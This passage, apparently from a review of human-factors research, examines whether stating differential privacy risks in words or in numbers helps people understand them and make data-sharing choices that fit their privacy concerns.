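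Bodenberger and Thommes explain the gap by ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer a known probability to an unknown one. Even people who interpret "likely" correctly don't know that they have, so they pay less for a ticket because they are unsure of its odds. A researcher's list of definitions can't solve this problem, because readers see only the word when they choose.

The result doesn't show whether vague notifications make people share less data, because the tickets offered a gain, while a privacy risk is a possible loss. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research suggesting that ambiguity aversion may hold only for gains with moderate to high chances. Giving the number also didn't guarantee a sensible price. Both groups asked for about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning, which is worth 2 pence.

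### Describing differential privacy in words

Privacy researchers have mostly compared one verbal description with another. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020) had US workers on Mechanical Turk imagine a health app that asked 14 questions, some about sensitive topics such as income or drug use. Some participants read that the company used central differential privacy, in which it holds the true answers and adds noise later. Others read that it used local differential privacy, in which the phone adds noise before sending the answers.

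The first descriptions defined the technique and named organisations that used it. Participants who read them were more willing to give the company's server their sensitive answers than those who read only about the benefits of sharing. But across all 14 questions, they chose to do this more often with central differential privacy (54.0%) than with local (49.7%), although local protects them better. The difference disappeared once the researchers removed the organisations' names, which suggests that readers had judged the technique partly by who used it.

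Xiong and colleagues then wrote descriptions that explained the consequences of a break-in. Readers learned that their information might leak under the central kind but would stay protected under the local kind. Willingness to share with the server was now higher for the local kind, at 58.7% against 52.6% for the central kind. Franzen and colleagues later reused the text for the central kind as CityCar's notification without figures.

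In a separate experiment, 540 people answered questions about what they had read, including whether an attacker who got into the database could see their real answers. For central differential privacy, 19.3% answered that question correctly after reading the definition, compared with 87.2% after reading the consequences. The second text nearly states the answer, as a notification should. Its readers did poorly on matters it didn't spell out. Only 40.7% knew that employees could see the real answers, and 14.0% knew that the technique makes the company's statistics less accurate.

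Kühtreiber, Pak and Reinhardt (2022), in *Replication*, repeated the work in Germany with samples of 518 and 937 people. They set quotas for age and gender, but only about a tenth of each sample was 55 or older. Participants who read about either kind of differential privacy wanted to share significantly more than those who read about no protection, and the effect was larger than in the original study. Participants were again most willing to share after reading the text on the consequences of local differential privacy, and understanding was again poor.

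Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions that people might come across from companies, news outlets and academic papers. They sorted these into six themes: praise for the technique, how it works, what it makes possible, which well-known organisations use it, how little risk people run, and the technical definition. They then showed 1,208 people either one short description per theme or none. Participants imagined that a pay transparency initiative wanted their salary or that a research charity wanted their medical records.

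Every description of differential privacy led people to expect more protection from at least one kind of leak. The description about risk ("individuals incur almost no risk by joining the dataset") had the broadest effect. It raised the odds that people thought their data was safe from hackers by a factor of 2.6, and from a court order by a factor of 1.9. Under central differential privacy, both beliefs are normally wrong, because the organisation still holds the original data. Most of the 76 descriptions didn't make clear which kind of differential privacy they were about.

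None of the six descriptions significantly changed people's willingness to share, which contradicts the findings of Xiong and colleagues. Cummings and colleagues point to differences in method. Xiong's team used longer texts, showed them again to people who failed a check question and, in the experiments on sharing, excluded those who still failed. Most app users will glance at a notification once, so the results of Cummings and colleagues probably better reflect what happens in practice. But the German replication makes it hard to conclude that such descriptions never affect sharing.

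### One sentence for every ε

Xiong and colleagues' first description states that "the probability that an individual's information is inferred is low". A company could print this sentence both at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 4. If the base risk is 50%, "low" is strictly wrong even at ε = 0.1, because only the increase in risk is low. Their text on local differential privacy more carefully describes the probability as similar to what it would be if the person had opted out. That wording is reasonable at ε = 0.1, but not at ε = 4, where an observer can become almost certain.

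Real organisations have used equally flexible language. In a description that Xiong and colleagues included with minor changes, the US Census Bureau promised that personal information would be "fully protected". Readers could not have told from this promise whether the bureau would set a total ε of 19.61 for its redistricting data, as it did, or a value ten times smaller.

Nanayakkara and colleagues use the term "privacy theater" for presenting meaningless protection as meaningful. *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* makes the related point that organisations which don't disclose their settings may obscure how limited their protection is. The German results suggest that this could help organisations collect more data, because people offered more after reading about a technique without being told how strong its protection was.

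Words could distinguish strong protection from weak if someone fixed their meaning. A regulator might reserve "strong protection" for ε below some limit, as the European Commission reserved "rare" for side effects below 0.1%. But there is no agreed limit, and readers may not notice fine gradations. In the English survey, 51.9% considered a "very common" side effect likely and 45.0% a "common" one, compared with 8.1%, 5.8% and 4.1% for the three lower categories. Respondents seem to have treated the five levels as roughly two. Two levels would still separate ε = 0.1 from ε = 4, which today's wording does not do.

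Hedges such as "may" are even less informative. When a company tells customers after a breach that their data "may have been affected", it could mean one customer in a thousand or nearly all of them. In the trial with 339 people, saying that a side effect "may affect" rather than "will affect" patients made no material difference, perhaps because participants paid little attention to the verb and relied on the frequency given with it. A breach notice without a frequency leaves readers with only the verb. "May" is still the honest word while the company doesn't know whose records the attackers copied, provided the company says that it doesn't know.

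### What speaks for words

The best argument for words is that they can convey the gist of a risk, including things a percentage leaves out. After reading two plain sentences, most of Xiong and colleagues' participants knew that a hacker could get their real answers from a central database, which they could not have learned from the figure "52%".

For some risks, people may also care more about whether something can happen at all than about how likely it is. In another survey, Cummings and colleagues told 1,216 people how likely various leaks were, using no percentages, only comparisons with the chance of someone breaking into their bank account in the next year. Among people who worried about hackers, the odds of sharing their data were about twice as high when the risk equalled that chance as when it exceeded it, and three times as high when there was no risk. Among those who worried about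 law enforcement or about other organisations getting their data, only the promise of no risk made a significant difference. The comparison also shows that words can express the size of a risk without a vague adjective, although readers need a rough idea of how often such break-ins happen.

Words also suit risks that nobody can quantify, such as a break-in to CityCar's database. Rosen and colleagues warn that readers may take numbers to be more certain than the evidence supports, and recommend considering ranges. Admitting that the risk is unknown would be better than inventing a figure such as "1 in 10,000". The Commission's scale for side effects uses the category "not known" for frequencies that nobody can estimate from the available data. A privacy notification could likewise give a number for the risk that differential privacy limits and state that the risk of a break-in is unknown.

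Xiong and colleagues defend leaving ε out altogether. They doubt that ordinary users could choose a value by understanding how the technique works, and expect them to rely on experts, as they already do with privacy policies that hardly anyone reads. If a company's practices are inadequate, experts will often find out, and lawsuits may follow. But this works only if the company publishes ε somewhere, so the argument supports moving the number from the pop-up to a technical document, not keeping it secret.

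Readers also have reason to be suspicious when companies prefer words. Bodenberger and Thommes summarise research showing that people like to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them in words, partly because they can keep their credibility when a vague forecast turns out to be wrong. A company that promises "almost no risk" has a similar advantage, since no later event could clearly prove the phrase false.

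### From side effects to bounds above 50%

Most of the medical trials concern risks of a few per cent or less, where words make people overestimate the risk and numbers reassure them. Printing the number in CityCar's notification would probably make the risk seem larger, because few people who read "low risk" will think of 52%. So the medical finding that numbers make people more willing to accept a treatment is no reason to expect numbers to make people more willing to share data.

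Fatigue and headache after vaccination are a closer comparison, because their rates of 47% and 41% are near CityCar's figure. For these side effects, the word and the number led to similar average estimates, and the number's main advantage was that people's estimates varied less. This advantage should also apply to privacy warnings, since it doesn't depend on whether the word suggests too high or too low a risk. The evidence on very small risks would apply best to something like the annual chance of a data breach, but there are almost no reliable figures for that.

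The trials also count participants as accurate if their estimate matches the printed number, which is too generous a test for privacy bounds. Even in medicine this can mislead, since some of the 41% with a headache after vaccination would have had one anyway. The problem is much greater for CityCar's customers, because someone who remembers "52%" perfectly may not realise that the base risk was already 50%. "Sharing your data makes a correct guess slightly more likely" would explain this better than the bare percentage, but readers couldn't tell an increase of 2 points from one of 10 unless "slightly" had a fixed meaning.

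## Understanding a risk and feeling that one understands it

The argument for numbers assumes that people who see a figure such as 52% understand the risk better than people who read "slightly more likely", and that they can tell whether they have understood it. Three experiments bear on this assumption, but only the CityCar study tested readers of numbers and readers of words with the same questions.

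### Formats from medicine

Franzen and colleagues borrowed from medicine because privacy researchers had hardly studied how to communicate quantified risks, while medical researchers had worked on the problem for twenty years. The decisions are also similar, since a patient considering a treatment and a customer considering sharing data both face a choice that changes the probability of something bad happening.

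The team searched medical review papers from the previous fifteen years and found six ways to write a probability, four of which they rejected. People tend to misjudge risks written as "1 in 117". They also easily misunderstand the "number needed to treat", which for privacy would be how many people must share their data for one of them, on average, to be identified. A fraction such as "half" is easy to grasp but too coarse to express 52%, and there was too little research on odds.

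That left percentages and simple frequencies, which state a risk as a count out of a total. The reviews advise rounding percentages to whole numbers and warn about percentages below 1%, which cannot occur here because the base risk is 50%. For simple frequencies, they recommend small totals, preferably multiples of ten, and a count other than 1. "26 out of 50" follows this advice. "52 out of 100" has a larger total than necessary, and "5 out of 10" would have rounded the 52% risk down to the base risk.

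The reviews also suggest giving readers something to compare the risk with. Franzen and colleagues adopted two such comparisons. One is the risk without the treatment, which for CityCar is the base risk. The other is the opposite outcome, as in "5% have side effects, 95% do not", which keeps the text from stressing only the bad or only the good result. They dropped comparisons with the average person's risk because measuring it would require unacceptable surveillance. They also dropped comparisons with familiar dangers because they had no data for them. Most people don't know whether 52% is a lot for a privacy risk, so CityCar's customers could judge it only against the base risk, if their version of the pop-up mentioned it.

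### Seven versions of one pop-up

Six of the seven notifications gave the risk as a percentage or a simple frequency, whether alone, with the opposite outcome, or with the base risk. The versions with the opposite outcome added that the visit would remain undetected in 24 out of 50 statistics, or 48%. The versions with the base risk added that guessing without the statistics would reveal the visit in 25 out of 50, or 50%, and called this "only marginally different", which also gave readers an interpretation of the number in words.

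The description without numbers had performed best in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, so the numbers were compared with a strong alternative.

Participants rated their felt understanding by stating how far they agreed that they had understood the notification, that they could assess the risk of the authority knowing about a visit, and that the notification contained all the information they wanted about differential privacy.

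| Notification | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Correct answers (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 5.60 | 1.79 |
| 52% | 5.07 | 1.61 |
| 52%, with the opposite outcome | 5.11 | 1.88 |
| 52%, with the base risk | 4.99 | 1.58 |
| 26 out of 50 | 4.88 | 1.69 |
| 26 out of 50, with the opposite outcome | 5.05 | 1.63 |
| 26 out of 50, with the base risk | 4.58 | 1.98 |

Readers of the words felt, on average, that they understood more than readers of any numerical version. The overall test showed that the choice of notification affected felt understanding, but when the team compared the versions in pairs, only the difference between the words (5.60) and one other version (4.58) was significant. Seven versions make 21 pairs, and with so many tests some differences will look significant by chance. The team used a strict correction to prevent this, which also makes real differences harder to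 detect. A single comparison between the words and all the numerical versions together (average 4.96) would have been more sensitive.

Objective understanding did not differ significantly between the notifications. If the notifications had no effect, scores would still vary this much about 31% of the time. The simple frequency with the base risk scored highest (1.98), although a sentence in the paper's discussion names another version as the highest. The percentage with the base risk scored lowest (1.58), even though it contains the same information. If learning the base risk had helped people much, both versions should have scored well, so chance probably explains much of the ranking.

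All seven groups scored below 2, the average expected from guessing. The mean across all 343 participants was 1.74, a shortfall that is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large. Many participants must have held false beliefs that led them to the wrong answer.

Some participants may have got these beliefs from the notification. One statement was that the authority "can determine" whether the participant visited the city hospital. The correct answer was "false", but people who had just read that up to 26 out of 50 statistics "will reveal" a visit had good reason to choose "true". The text without figures supported the right answer, because it said that nobody could learn the customer's personal information from the statistics. Another statement was that there was no risk without CityCar's data. Only the versions with the base risk had told readers that this was false. The paper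 adds up the four answers, so its results don't show which statements misled people.

Rushing may also have contributed. In a small trial, the team had found that careful readers needed about 12 minutes for the study, but the actual participants took less than nine on average.

### What the CityCar test left out

The team did not test whether people understood the size of the risk, to be fair to those who read the notification in words. One statement was about whether the risk was higher or lower than if CityCar shared nothing. Customers would answer "higher" whether they thought sharing raised the authority's chance of being right from 50% to 52% or from 0% to 52%. Those who thought it rose from 0% would have badly misunderstood the notification, but their answers to this question would not show it.

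The test could therefore show whether a number distracts people from the general idea of differential privacy, but not whether they learn from it how large the risk is, which is why a company would print it. Franzen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to future research. A later study could also ask about the size of the risk and report those answers separately to keep the comparison between the two texts fair.

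Franzen and colleagues write that their numerical notifications and the words perform "equally well", but their data cannot show this. Given how much individual scores varied, the margin of error for the difference between any two versions is about plus or minus 0.4 correct answers. The simple frequency with the base risk could therefore be better than the words by more than half an answer or worse by a fifth of one. To show that two notifications work equally well, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. If they chose a quarter of an answer, they would need roughly 250 people per version instead of 49.

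### A manager who might guess the answer

Nanayakkara and colleagues did ask about the size of the risk. They surveyed 963 US adults on Prolific, using their scenario of the manager who tries to guess an employee's answer. Some participants imagined a voluntary workplace survey, which the employee could skip, and others imagined a compulsory one, where the employee could only tell the truth or lie. The researchers avoided the term "differential privacy" so that participants would not look it up.

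The researchers tested three explanations, each at four values of ε from 0.1 to 4. The "odds text" stated how many out of 100 potential reports would lead the manager to believe the employee had answered no. At ε = 0.5, it gave 39 if the employee did not take part and 61 if they did. The second explanation added an icon array to each of these frequencies, a grid of symbols in which the coloured share shows the size of the risk. The third, "sample reports", gave no probabilities, only five figures that the manager might receive if the employee took part and five if they did not.

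Participants then judged whether two statements were true or answered "I don't know". The first was that the manager would be more likely to think they had answered no if they really had than if they had lied or not taken part. This was true at every ε. The second was that the manager would be more than twice as likely to think so, which was true at ε = 2 and 4 but false at 0.1 and 0.5. A reader who sees 39 and 61 can work out that the second statement is false, because 61 is less than twice 39.

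Participants could look at the explanation again while they answered, so the questions tested whether they could use the figures, not whether they remembered them or understood why noise protects people. That is a sensible test for a notification, which people can also see when they decide.

Readers did far better with the odds text and the icon arrays than with the sample reports. The odds of a higher score, meaning the number of people who reach a certain score divided by the number who don't, were 4.68 times as large with the odds text as with the sample reports, and 7.56 times as large with the icon arrays. If half the readers of the sample reports had reached a certain score, these ratios would mean that about 82% of those who read the odds text and 88% of those who saw the icon arrays did too. The paper reports no direct test between the odds text and the icon arrays.

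The researchers also included a group whose company used no privacy protection, so the manager could tell from the exact count what the employee had done, and both statements were true. People who saw the icon arrays had 2.36 times the odds of a higher score, although the researchers had expected the version without privacy protection to be the easiest to understand. The odds text made no significant difference. People may find it easier to compare two risks in a picture than to work out a consequence from a story, even when the consequence is certain.

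### Why the sample reports failed

People who saw sample reports did worse than the group without protection, with an odds ratio of 0.32. The particular figures they saw are probably part of the reason. Nanayakkara and colleagues list these figures in an appendix to an earlier version of their paper. At ε = 0.1, the five reports for an employee who did not take part were 4.0, −12.2, 2.4, 23.7 and −13.5. For an employee who took part and answered no, they were 7.1, 3.4, −14.8, −23.0 and 0.0.

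The manager should suspect the employee if the figure in a report is above 0.5. By this rule, three of the five reports would incriminate an employee who stayed out, but only two would incriminate one who answered no. The examples therefore made staying out look riskier than answering no, when it was actually less risky. Everyone assigned to sample reports at this ε saw the same ten figures, and participants had to work out the 0.5 rule for themselves.

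More typical examples would have helped only a little. The true frequencies at ε = 0.1 are 48 and 52 out of 100, and recognising such a small difference would take thousands of examples rather than five. Concrete examples therefore cannot replace a probability when the protection is strong, but they work better when it is weak. At ε = 4, one of the five reports incriminated the employee who stayed out and four incriminated the one who answered no.

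Scores across the three explanations rose slightly as ε increased. Nanayakkara and colleagues suspect that people find it easier to compare figures that are far apart, such as 7 and 93, than figures that are close, such as 48 and 52. If so, people understand the figures least well when ε is low and the protection is strongest. But "true" was the right answer to both statements at ε = 2 and 4, and to only one at ε = 0.1 and 0.5, so people who tend to agree with any statement would also have scored better at the higher values.

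People who were very worried about retaliation scored higher than those who weren't worried at all. The researchers think the very worried participants may have put more effort into understanding the explanation. More than three quarters of participants described themselves as at least "concerned", so scores might be lower among people with less at stake.

### The comparison with words that is missing

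Another group in the manager study read an explanation in words that the company would add random noise to the results, so the manager would be less likely to infer the employee's answer than without the protection. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not show this group the two statements that tested objective understanding, reasoning that the statements have no correct answer unless the explanation specifies ε. The claim that the manager is "more than twice as likely" to suspect the employee is true at ε = 2 and false at ε = 0.5, but the explanation in words is the same for both values.

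For objective understanding, the study compares the odds text and icon arrays with sample reports and with no protection, but not with words. Readers can easily miss this because the abstract describes the odds-based explanations as more effective than existing approaches that gloss over ε. For the comparison with words, that conclusion rests on whether people felt they had enough information to decide.

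The researchers had a defensible reason for leaving out the test, since nobody can learn from a text what it doesn't contain. But that follows from logic alone, without an experiment. An experiment could have shown whether readers of the numbers better understand something that both texts could teach, such as the fact that answering no increases the risk at all. The first statement would have tested this. The researchers concede in a footnote that the statement could also be called true for readers of the words, but note that the difference practically disappears when ε is very close to zero.

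People who read the odds text felt better informed than people who read the words (odds ratio 1.76), and so did people who saw the icon arrays (1.66). If half the people who read the words had given at least a certain rating, 64% of the odds text group and 62% of the icon array group would have done so. The 95% confidence intervals start at 1.07 and 1.02, so the true effects could be tiny. Sample reports had no advantage over the words. None of the three explanations made people significantly more confident about their decision than the words did.

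Readers of the odds text and the icon arrays tended to feel that they had understood more than readers of the words did (odds ratios 1.61 and 1.46), though neither difference was significant. The CityCar result was the opposite, with readers of words feeling that they had understood more.

### Three ways to explain the same protection

Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues compared three numerical explanations and included no description of differential privacy in words alone. In their scenario, a school surveys its students about drug use and lets parents query the protected database. A mother, Eve, wants to find out whether her son Bob uses drugs.

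All three explanations used an ε of about 1.1. One group of students read that Bob had a privacy risk of 75%. Another read that the school changes some answers at random and stores Bob's true answer with a probability of 75%. The third group read a paraphrase of the definition, in which the true result is at most three times as probable as it would be if Bob did not use drugs. Every student also read about k-anonymity, with Bob hidden in a group of four, so that the researchers could use it for comparison.

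| Explanation | Students | Felt understanding (0 to 1) | Objective understanding (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk of 75% | 27 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| True answer stored with 75% | 30 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| At most three times as probable | 33 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

For k-anonymity, the same students averaged between 0.70 and 0.78 on felt understanding and between 0.73 and 0.77 on objective understanding.

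The choice of explanation strongly affected how well students felt they understood the risk, but the overall test found no significant effect on objective understanding. The researchers still compared each of the two 75% explanations with the definition. Neither comparison was significant, but in the results section they treat both as support for the hypothesis that these explanations help people understand. In the discussion, they correctly write that they found no difference in objective understanding, although with about 30 students per group only a fairly large difference would have shown up.

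They also state that scores of about 0.5 are what one would expect from guessing. But their appendix lists three possible answers to each question, so guessing would give about 0.33. The students had therefore understood something, though none answered all four questions about differential privacy correctly.

One of these questions, about what would happen if the privacy parameter were 0, was a poor test. The answer closest to correct is that the database would provide "only false data" unrelated to the students' data. But a student who understood differential privacy well had good reason to reject this answer, because if every answer to a yes-or-no question were false, Eve could learn the truth about Bob by reversing the one she got.

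The students also said which technique would better prevent a breach of privacy in the scenario. Those who read either of the 75% explanations mostly favoured k-anonymity. They may have thought that hiding among four people leaves a risk of 25%, which sounds much better than 75%. But in the study's example, three of the four students in Bob's group use drugs, so Eve could conclude with a probability of 75% that Bob does too. None of the explanations mentioned that Eve had a 50% chance of guessing right without any data. Giving a number without this base risk may have made the protection look weaker than it was.

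The participants were unusually capable readers. All were students in Berlin, 66 of the 90 studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and they spent an average of 35 minutes on the study. Of the 249 people who responded, only 93 answered the questions about both techniques, and the rest may have found the material harder. Customers reading a pop-up would probably do worse.

### Are readers of words overconfident?

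In the study by Franzen and colleagues, people who read words rated their understanding at 5.60 out of 7, higher than people who read numbers did, but they scored no better on the test and did worse than guessing. The researchers therefore regard the high rating as overconfidence. They suggest that numbers may make people more cautious, and so more likely to look for further information before they consent, which would make the lower confidence of people who read numbers an advantage.

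People who score below chance shouldn't feel confident in their understanding, and neither should the parents who failed the quiz on a learning app's privacy policy.

But people who read the numbers also scored below chance, and even the least confident group rated its understanding at 4.58, above the middle of the scale. By the researchers' own standard, all seven groups were overconfident. The numbers lowered people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.64 points on average, but those ratings were still far too high for what people had learned.

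The ratings and the test also covered different things. People can truthfully say that they understood a notification and then fail a question about something it never mentioned, such as the base risk. Those who read the notification in words had learned that their data might leak if someone broke into the company's database. Most people in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues grasped this after reading a similar text, but the CityCar test didn't ask about it. Some of the confidence among those who read the words may therefore have been justified. The rating of whether people had all the information they wanted measures satisfaction more than understanding, and it counted for a third of the score.

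People may also have given low ratings because the text confused them. The group that differed significantly from the group given words had one of the longest notifications, including a difficult sentence about a guess that "reveals" a visit in 25 out of 50 statistics. A confused reader and a cautious reader may both choose 4 on the scale, but the confused reader may not know what they missed, and so may not know what to look up.

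In the manager study, Nanayakkara and colleagues found no sign that numbers make people more cautious. Felt understanding did not differ significantly between the odds text and the words, and readers of the odds text more often felt they had enough information. CityCar's verbal text described a concrete danger, while the employees in the manager study read only that noise would make a correct inference less likely. The numerical texts also differed, because the odds text explained what it was counting and gave a figure for each choice. Whether numbers make people less confident therefore seems to depend on how well the researchers wrote both texts.

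Felt understanding also depends on who is reading. In the manager study, men had 1.65 times the odds of reporting a better understanding, and people with better internet skills also felt that they understood more, but neither group scored higher on the test. In the CityCar study, felt understanding was lower among the people most concerned about privacy than among those with moderate concern. A rating of 5 can reflect a person's general self-confidence as much as the quality of the notification.

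Lower confidence helps only if it occurs mainly among people who misunderstand the risk, and even a reliable difference in average confidence would not show this. Suppose 100 people read about a risk in words and 100 read about it as a number, and half of each group understand it. All the readers of the words rate their understanding at 5.6. Among the readers of the number, those who understood rate theirs at 3 and those who didn't rate theirs at 6, for an average of 4.5. The number seems to have made people more cautious, but only the readers who understood it are less confident than the readers of the words.

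Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues come closest to testing this. They repeated their analysis on the 56 students who had completed the study and did not already know about privacy techniques. Students who felt they understood k-anonymity tended to score higher on it, with a correlation of 0.36. The researchers report no such correlation for differential privacy, although every explanation of it contained a number. The study could have missed a weak correlation with so few students, but the result does not support the idea that a number by itself helps people judge their own understanding.

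### How to test whether people know what they have understood

To test the claim about overconfidence, researchers need to measure calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. After each true-or-false statement, they could ask participants how sure they are of their answer, from 50% for a guess to 100%. If people are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence will be correct.

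Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Suppose readers of the words are 75% sure on average and right 45% of the time, while readers of the number are 65% sure and right 43% of the time. The first group is overconfident by 30 points and the second by 22. Such a result would support Franzen and colleagues much better than their present data do, because confidence and understanding would be measured on the same scale.

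Good calibration isn't enough, because someone who guesses every answer and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing. The test should also show that people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The argument for numbers depends on this, because customers must be able to notice which part of a notification they have misunderstood. The manager study collected test answers and ratings of felt understanding from the same people, so its data could show whether the two are related among readers of the odds text. The data couldn't show whether words do worse, because the people who read the words took no test.

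Questions about the size of the risk would be especially useful here. Researchers could ask CityCar's customers whether sharing raises the authority's chance of a correct guess by about 2 in 100 or by about 50 in 100. Customers who read the version in words should say they are guessing, because that version doesn't contain the answer. If they are confident anyway, that would show overconfidence much more clearly than the ratings in the CityCar study could. But customers who read only "52%" might confidently choose 50 in 100, in which case the number would have made them falsely certain.

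Finally, researchers would need to test whether people who doubt their understanding look for more information. Franzen and colleagues value caution because it may lead people to do this, but their participants could not do so within the pop-up. A future study could add a "Tell me more" button and record who presses it. If the argument for numbers is right, people who misunderstand the risk should press it more often after reading a number than after reading words. If they feel less sure but close the pop-up just as quickly, their consent is no better informed.

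## Whether the choice follows the person's own concerns

Understanding a risk improves consent only if people use that understanding when they decide. The share of people who agree cannot show whether they did, because some customers may agree to something they object to after reading reassuring wording, and others may refuse something they don't object to because they misread a number.

Some studies have treated more sharing as a success. When people shared more after reading about differential privacy, Xiong and colleagues described the increase as a positive effect of the explanation. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro criticise this view in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*. They expect a good explanation to make people less willing to share when the protection is weak.

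A well-informed choice should depend on both the size of the risk and the person's concerns. Decision fit measures only whether the choice matches the concerns. Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth say an interface supports informed decisions if people with greater concerns donate data less often and this link is statistically significant.

### How people read "53%"

Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth first tested six short texts on 329 people. CityCar wanted to share visitor statistics with the city's transport department, and this time customers could decline. Three texts only described differential privacy. The other three said that the risk of someone discovering a visit was "lower than 53%". One of these gave only this figure, one also explained how the company adds randomness, and one also explained that the company changes the data just enough to protect people while keeping it useful.

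According to the researchers, participants took 53% for a very high risk and did not see that an increase of only three percentage points was a strength. One participant was willing to share anonymised data but found the notification "not very comforting at 53% probability". However, none of the three texts mentioned that an observer would have a 50% chance of guessing right anyway, so participants could not have calculated the increase. They had good reason to worry about a sentence that seems to mean that someone will probably find out.

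Few of the 172 people who read the 53% figure remembered it. Later, 24 gave exactly 53%, and 56 gave an answer between 45% and 55%. About 59% of people donated, whether or not the number was included.

Privacy concern predicted the decision in only one of the six groups, the 46 people who read the number together with the explanation of why the protection works (p = 0.007). In that group, those who donated averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale of privacy concern, and those who declined averaged 6.1. People who read a number in plain text can therefore make choices that fit their concerns. But the number alone cannot explain the result, because the other two texts contained the same number and their readers' concern did not predict their decisions.

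### Five ways to show a risk of 22%

For the main experiment, the researchers lowered the base risk, so that donating raised the risk from 20% to 22%. They recorded 378 decisions by US workers on Mechanical Turk, each of whom saw one of five interfaces. The first said only that differential privacy protects people's data, and the second gave the two percentages in a sentence. The third had linked sliders that let people change the base risk and see the risk after donating. The fourth showed the percentages as an icon array of 100 circles, with the two extra circles in a lighter colour. The fifth combined the sliders with an icon array that changed as people moved them.

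| Interface | Decisions | Donated | Concern, donors (1 to 7) | Concern, others (1 to 7) | p-value of the link | Average recalled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 72 | 72% | 5.76 | 5.86 | 0.54 | 53% |
| Number in text | 82 | 67% | 5.90 | 5.85 | 0.76 | 48% |
| Sliders | 77 | 71% | 5.55 | 5.74 | 0.32 | 50% |
| Icon array | 76 | 63% | 5.81 | 5.98 | 0.26 | 53% |
| Sliders and icon array | 71 | 72% | 5.61 | 6.25 | 0.003 | 48% |

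Concern was significantly linked to choice only among people who saw the combined interface. In the researchers' model of this group, the chance of donating fell from 99% among the least concerned to 36% among the most concerned. Among people who saw the number in text, donors were, if anything, slightly more concerned than those who declined.

A significant link in one group and a non-significant one in another do not prove that the groups differ. The researchers therefore also analysed all five groups in one model and found that the link was significantly stronger with the combined interface than with the number in text (p = 0.01). But the number in text, their baseline, had the weakest link of all. The combined interface's advantage over words is less certain, because a rough calculation from the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.04 before any correction for multiple comparisons.

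The experiment gives little evidence that the number itself helps. Adding it to the text did not improve the fit, whether alone, with only the sliders, or with only the icon array. Across the two studies, two of the seven groups that saw a number showed a significant fit, compared with none of the four that saw only words. The two successful groups saw very different interfaces, so it is hard to say what helped them.

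The donation rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.70). Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth conclude that organisers of data collections need not fear that stating the risk will reduce donations. However, with groups of this size, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 9 when the risk is given as a number in text instead of in words.

The researchers also asked people which option they had chosen, on the assumption that people remember an informed choice better. The number in text did best, with 92% remembering correctly, and the icon array did worst, with 74%. The combined interface reached 87%, about the same as words. But the number in text also had the weakest link between people's concerns and their choices, which suggests that the two tests are not both good measures of an informed decision.

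### A good fit without knowing the risk

After the decision, the researchers asked participants to imagine a hospital visit that others would have a 20% chance of guessing if the participants did not share their data. Participants then estimated the chance if they did share it. The correct answer was 22%, but the average estimates in the five groups ranged from 48% to 53%. Although the question stated the base risk, participants thought on average that sharing would raise it by about 30 percentage points instead of two.

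The answers also varied widely, with standard deviations of 25 to 29 points. Random guesses between 1 and 100 would average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 29. Some participants must have done more than guess, including people with stronger numeracy who had used the sliders, but most groups' answers were little better than random.

This includes the people who saw the combined interface, whose average answer was 48%. Their choices followed their concerns even though many of them did not know how large the risk was. Some may have understood the figure while deciding and forgotten it minutes later. But by Bekker's definition, an informed decision also requires relevant information, and the experiment does not show that they had it.

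People's choices can match their concerns perfectly even when none of them has given informed consent. This would happen if those who dislike sharing data refused every request and those who don't mind accepted every request, all without reading them.

Better understanding could weaken the link between concern and choice. At ε = 0.1, donating adds two percentage points to the risk, and a worried customer who understands this may decide that the increase is too small to matter. If all worried customers reasoned this way, nearly everyone would donate, and concern would no longer predict the choice. Decision fit is therefore most useful as a test when the risk is large enough for informed people to disagree about it. The CityCar experiment tested strong protection, so a weak link there could mean either that people ignored the number or that they understood it.

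The participants also decided quickly, taking an average of 17 seconds with words and up to 24 seconds with the icon array. The spread in each group suggests that the typical person was even faster. All the interfaces had tabs explaining how and why differential privacy works, but only 9% to 18% of people used them, and the rate was lowest with the combined interface. The researchers suggest that the interactive elements may have satisfied people's need for information or used up their attention. Real customers would probably also spend about 20 seconds on such a request, but that leaves little time to explore a pair of linked sliders.

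### General concern and the request at hand

The concern score comes from a standard questionnaire about internet privacy, in which people state how much it bothers them that companies collect their data, how important it is to them to control this, and how much they want to know about what companies do. Only the first gives a clear reason to decline CityCar's request. A customer who cares most about control and openness may donate because the company asks permission and explains the risk, yet this choice would count in the statistics as a poor fit with the customer's concerns.

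Most of the scores were also high and close together. Group averages ranged from 5.6 to 5.9 out of 7, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment mostly compared concerned people with very concerned people. Even the donors who saw the combined interface averaged 5.6. Such a narrow range makes a link between concern and donation hard to detect. With about 75 people per group, the researchers could reliably have detected only gaps of about half a point or more between donors and the rest, so the 0.2-point gaps with the sliders and the icon array may be real.

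Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth gave people the questionnaire before the decision, because those who had just donated might otherwise have described themselves as less concerned. But people who have just stated how much they value their privacy may feel they should act accordingly. All five groups answered the questionnaire first, so this does not explain why one interface did better, but it may have made people's choices match their concerns more closely than they would in an app.

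In *To Share or Not to Share*, Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023) used the same questionnaire and found only a weak link between people's general concern and the risks they accept. They asked 311 people, most of them in the UK, to imagine that a non-profit organisation wanted their data. Some were asked for their medical records, to improve treatments, and others for 30 days of their instant messages, to build a free language-learning app. Each person then decided 225 times whether to share, each time reading that data misuse could occur in 1 out of a certain number of cases.

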